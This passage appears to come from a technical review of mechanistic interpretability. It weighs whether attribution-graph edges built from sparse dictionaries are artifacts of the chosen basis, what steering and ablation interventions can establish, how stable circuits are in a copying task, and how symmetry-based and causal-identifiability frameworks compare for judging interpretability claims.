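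Combining several features rarely turned a failed match into a passing one. In the third setting, using a weighted combination of features from the second dictionary raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Recombination helped much more in the language model's graphs, but combinations there could include any feature, whereas an ablation can remove only features that are active on the image. When Li restricted the language model's graphs to active features, recombination helped much less there too.

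The pass rates don't show that ablations carry over more reliably at later layers in general, because the dictionaries at layer 6 also had far more features active at once (552, compared with 76 in the third setting). All the dictionaries were trained on only 4,000 images, which may have made them less consistent. The test measures a feature's total effect on the output, so a pair could pass even if the effect travels along different edges in the two dictionaries' graphs.

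### Larger models and longer training

The evidence that individual edges often fail to recur extends beyond very small models. In Llama 3 8B, 70 per cent of features had no counterpart by Paulo and Belrose's test, so most edges probably have none either. The evidence that recombination can recover much of a graph comes only from two layers of a 70-million-parameter model.

Li's dictionaries might also have agreed better with more training. They learned from 200 million activations, while most of the public TopK autoencoders in the study saw 8.2 billion tokens. At the end of training, only 20 per cent of features had a counterpart at a cosine above 0.9, but that share had been rising. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share kept growing up to 10 billion tokens, although the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. But adding features to the dictionary reduced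 the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. It is therefore hard to predict how well graphs would agree for a large model with a large, well-trained dictionary.

None of these experiments retrained the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use. The features in those transcoders also switch on at a threshold, so small differences between seeds could again change which features appear in a graph. But the number of active features isn't fixed, so one feature switching on doesn't force another off.

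Gerasimov and colleagues propose choosing features that recur across many runs. They pooled the dictionaries from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. They evaluated its reconstruction and interpretability but not its attribution graphs. Even with a stable set of directions, small differences in preactivation could still change which features are active.

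## Can interventions show that an edge is more than an artifact of the basis?

If retraining a dictionary can remove an edge from a graph, the edge may not be a fact about the network. We can test it by changing an activation, running the rest of the model and measuring the effect, which doesn't depend on the basis used to describe the activations. But the test checks a prediction made in one basis, and the predictions of a graph in another basis can be equally accurate.

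### The edit and its description

Let F(h) be the model's output as a function of the activation h at one layer. If a researcher adds a vector Δ to h, the effect is

F(h + Δ) − F(h)

Like linear effects, this is the same in every basis, no matter how nonlinear the later layers are. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) express the common interventions on a dictionary feature as edits of this kind.

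| Intervention on feature i | Edit Δ |
|---|---|
| Steering | ε · dᵢ |
| Zero ablation | −zᵢ · dᵢ |
| Mean ablation | (rᵢ − zᵢ) · dᵢ |

Here dᵢ is the direction the feature writes, zᵢ is its activation on the prompt, rᵢ is its average activation, and the researcher chooses the number ε. All three edits leave the dictionary's reconstruction error unchanged. Steering needs only a direction and a size, so researchers with different dictionaries can run the same steering experiment. Ablation also needs zᵢ, so "feature i was removed" can describe different edits in different dictionaries, as in the earlier example of ablating (1, 0).

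Steering doesn't necessarily change only one feature either. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) points out that when feature directions aren't at right angles, intervening on one feature also changes others. For example, if two features are measured by an activation's dot products with (1, 0) and (1, 1), adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both by 1. A paper can avoid the ambiguity by publishing Δ itself for each prompt.

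### Two graphs that pass their own tests

In the earlier example with two sources and two targets, dictionary B had no edge from its second source to its second target, while dictionary A had one with a virtual weight of 1. Suppose a researcher raises the second source by 1 in each dictionary. The second target stays the same in B and rises by 1 in A, as each graph predicts. Both graphs can be right because the interventions are different: the researcher adds (0, 1) to the activation in B and (1, 1) in A.

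Each graph also predicts the other's experiment correctly once we translate the edit into its basis. No intervention can give us a reason to prefer one graph over the other, although an intervention could refute either graph if its weights were wrong. This holds for nonlinear effects too. Even if we knew F(h) for every possible h, we couldn't use those values to choose a basis, because writing h in another basis changes the formula for F but none of its values. To choose a basis, we need another criterion, such as how few units are active across many prompts or how little they interact.

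### What correlations leave undetermined

Before running any interventions, researchers often choose features whose activations vary with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of evidence can leave the effect of an intervention completely undetermined.

Suppose the observed activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The output could be either coordinate, or more generally

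F = h₂ + k(h₁ − h₂)

for any number k. All these functions agree on the observed activations, because the last term is zero there. But adding (1, 0) to an activation changes the output by k, which could be anything. Correlations, differences between class averages and linear probes (linear models that predict the output from activations) all use the same observed pairs, so none of them can determine k.

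The general result works the same way. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. If the average edit lies outside V, we can add a linear term to F that is zero on every observed activation but changes the effect of the edit by any amount. The proof assumes that F is smooth, that the edit affects the output only through F, and that adding such a term to any function under consideration gives another function under consideration. The last assumption matters most. A researcher who knew that the output depended only on h₂ could rule out every k except 0. Assuming that the gradient changes slowly wouldn't help, because the added term has a constant gradient.

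Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so V had at most 10 dimensions, and typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside it. More varied activations could span the whole space, in which case the proposition would no longer apply. Even then, a curved function could match every observed output but differ in slope at each of those points.

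Researchers who have the model's weights can easily get the missing information. Attribution patching estimates an edit's effect on a given prompt, and running the edited model gives the exact effect. The result is therefore a warning about choosing features by correlation, but it doesn't undermine the gradient-based scores in circuit papers.

Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 34.9 per cent to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that one correlation-type method ranked first barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues selected this example afterwards, so the averages are better evidence. Across four models, the gradient predicted the sign of a single feature's ablation effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for linear probes. The comparison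 somewhat disadvantages the probes, because they read only the final token and so predicted zero effect for features active elsewhere, which counted as wrong.

Gradients can also mispredict the effects of large interventions. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

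### Perturbing the features in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing a feature's activation and computing the new MLP outputs over a range of layers. They hold those outputs fixed, then run the original model from the last layer in the range. Holding them fixed avoids counting an effect twice, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers and its effect on one layer may already include part of what it writes to the next.

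Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when the attention patterns are also frozen. Changing a source feature in the model mostly repeats the calculation that gave the edge its weight. Indirect effects are the real test. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C, which requires the original MLPs to respond as the transcoder features would.

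To measure this, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on a later feature, counting all paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. That is good agreement, but both quantities ignore sign, so the test couldn't detect excitation mislabeled as inhibition, or the reverse.

They also made the same changes to the original model and to its frozen copy, and compared how later activations responded. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors compounded over further layers. The copy reproduced the sizes of the responses less accurately than their directions, especially with larger dictionaries, possibly because it keeps its normalisation fixed. So the graphs are least accurate over long paths, where the intervention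 tests are most informative. Better predictions of feature activations may not solve this. Li found that they can make output predictions worse, and leaves open whether they would select more faithful circuits.

The tests of individual explanations are looser. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once and choose the layer range with the largest effect. They also often set activations to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero has too little effect. In the acronym circuit, multiplying the activation of the feature for "A" as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply it by −5 to see a clear one. These choices make an effect easier to find but do little to test whether the edge weight was right.

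Some intervention results are still informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When researchers suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 in the ones place. Features for the approximate size of the sum hardly changed, which supports the graph, in which the model computes the last digit and the size separately. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

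Interventions can also distinguish two dictionaries when their graphs predict different results for the same edit. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaces all of these features with features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. Suppressing the earliest Copenhagen features might confirm both graphs. Blocking this reinforcement at a middle layer would be a better test, because only the per-layer graph predicts an effect.

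An edge can pass an intervention test even if the model doesn't use it on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive virtual weights connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Forcing the first feature in such a pair on would raise the second's preactivation, even if the connection never matters in normal use. A circuit meant to cover all prompts has this problem, but a graph for a single prompt avoids it by including only active features.

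### Many circuits for one copying task

Different graphs may also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this while keeping the units fixed. In their main task, the input is five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The rule is always the same, but the researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands.

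They ran the ACDC search three times for each condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. The overlap between circuits from different bands (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) averaged 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from repeated searches within a band overlapped only slightly more, averaging 0.80 and 0.39. Most of the variation therefore came from the search rather than from token frequency.

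The circuits nevertheless worked in similar ways. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Adding the edges specific to one band to those common to all conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the band itself.

They also replaced the whole residual stream at the final position with its value from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that prompt came from the same band. This intervention doesn't depend on the choice of basis. But in most of the models it worked best near the final layer, where the stream may already contain the answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model computed that answer.

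A control experiment strengthens the conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised mapping after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The two rules' circuits had an overlap of only 0.21, and adding one rule's edges didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

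Transfer was uneven in the largest model, where circuits from common tokens reached only 71.7 per cent accuracy on rare ones, while circuits from rare tokens reached 92.1 per cent on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. Their explanation is consistent with results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where rare-token circuits weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The copying results still seem best explained by one shared mechanism, although not every pair of circuits is interchangeable.

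The study also shows why ablating whole units is a poor test of edges. Across the five models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 when the researchers kept only the edges common to all conditions, and from 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. A test that ablates whole units can therefore make a circuit look accurate even if its diagram leaves out most of the connections it needs.

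### Does the argument extend to other bases?

Bayat Makou and colleagues could take an edge from one circuit and add it to another because all their circuits had the same units. A neuron circuit and a feature circuit have different units, so their edge overlap is zero by construction and their edges can't be exchanged directly. Swapping the whole activation vector still works, but the swap is the same under both descriptions, so it can't show that they divide the computation in the same way. The paper leaves open whether feature circuits vary as much as the circuits it studied.

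Li and Subramani provide some indirect evidence. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ablating a task's neuron circuit damaged performance on that task about as much as ablating its feature circuit, and the two circuits were similarly specific to the task. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons at one setting. We would expect these results if the two circuits described the same mechanism. But the damage could also be equal if they were successive steps of a longer computation, since the behaviour may fail without either step.

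A stronger test would be to write both ablations as explicit edits and compare their effects on the same later activations for each prompt. Matching effects would show that the two circuits correspond to the same change in the network, but not that either set of units is the right one. Shi and colleagues also caution that a dictionary can omit structure that affects behaviour, which limits what an intervention on its features can establish.

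### Symmetry or causal identifiability?

If experiments can't choose the units, researchers need another standard for judging claims about them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires some structure to survive a transformation:

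- **Inference equivariance:** users can predict the model's output by translating the input into their own terms and reasoning from there.
- **Information invariance:** the model's variables keep only what the task needs. Otherwise the first condition is impossible to check, since even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have about 10³⁰ possible values.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the variables mean the same to the model and the user, just as translating "black" as "noir" preserves which objects the word applies to.
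- **Structural invariance:** the model has a form that the user can reason about. Someone who can reason only with linear models couldn't follow a rule that depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

Feature attribution on raw inputs fails the second of these conditions, and sparse autoencoders fail the fourth because the computation that uses their features can take any form. Barbiero and colleagues describe an intervention as updating a concept's distribution after new evidence, and setting the concept to a constant is a special case. This description assumes the concepts are already fixed. The case for their approach is that no number of ablations can show whether a person would understand the units.

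*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) develops the approach further and calls a model invariant if transforming its representation leaves the output unchanged. For example, the function |z| is invariant to replacing z with −z. Unlike a change of basis, such a transformation changes the network's state, so this invariance doesn't make attribution scores independent of the basis.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for causal identifiability. Researchers should state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions define it, and which other explanations the evidence can't rule out. For an edge, the quantity might be how much a target's preactivation changes when a researcher adds a given vector at the source.

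Their central argument resembles the one about changes of basis. If an autoencoder has an encoder r and a decoder q, then for any invertible transformation a, the encoder a⁻¹ ∘ r and the decoder q ∘ a give the same reconstruction. Reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that one latent represents speech and another music. A sparsity penalty rules out many alternatives, but not necessarily all. To narrow them further, researchers usually need data in which the concepts vary separately. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method can't separate them.

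Joshi and colleagues object that the symmetry approach doesn't explain which practical failures follow from violating a symmetry, and that preferring structure humans understand could lead researchers to overlook structure that affects behaviour. The second objection is especially strong for circuits, because a network may use an intermediate quantity that has no human name. Barbiero and colleagues respond to the more general worry that their four symmetries aren't enough by saying that researchers can add more. Allowing additions makes the framework flexible but also harder to refute.

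Joshi and colleagues say that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under a different intervention are largely unverifiable. Their view seems too pessimistic for explicit edits, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with the edit. It is more plausible for claims such as "the model would have refused if it had seen the request as harmful", because nobody knows which edit corresponds to seeing the request that way.

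The two sides agree that a successful ablation isn't enough to support a feature's label, and Joshi and colleagues call the symmetry approach complementary to their own. But their framework gives more guidance on edges because the evidence it requires depends on the claim. They suggest that steering may need only the subspace for a group of related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge needs individual units. By the same reasoning, an edge between two features requires evidence that identifies each feature, while an edge between two boxes requires only that other valid dictionaries don't mix directions across the boxes.
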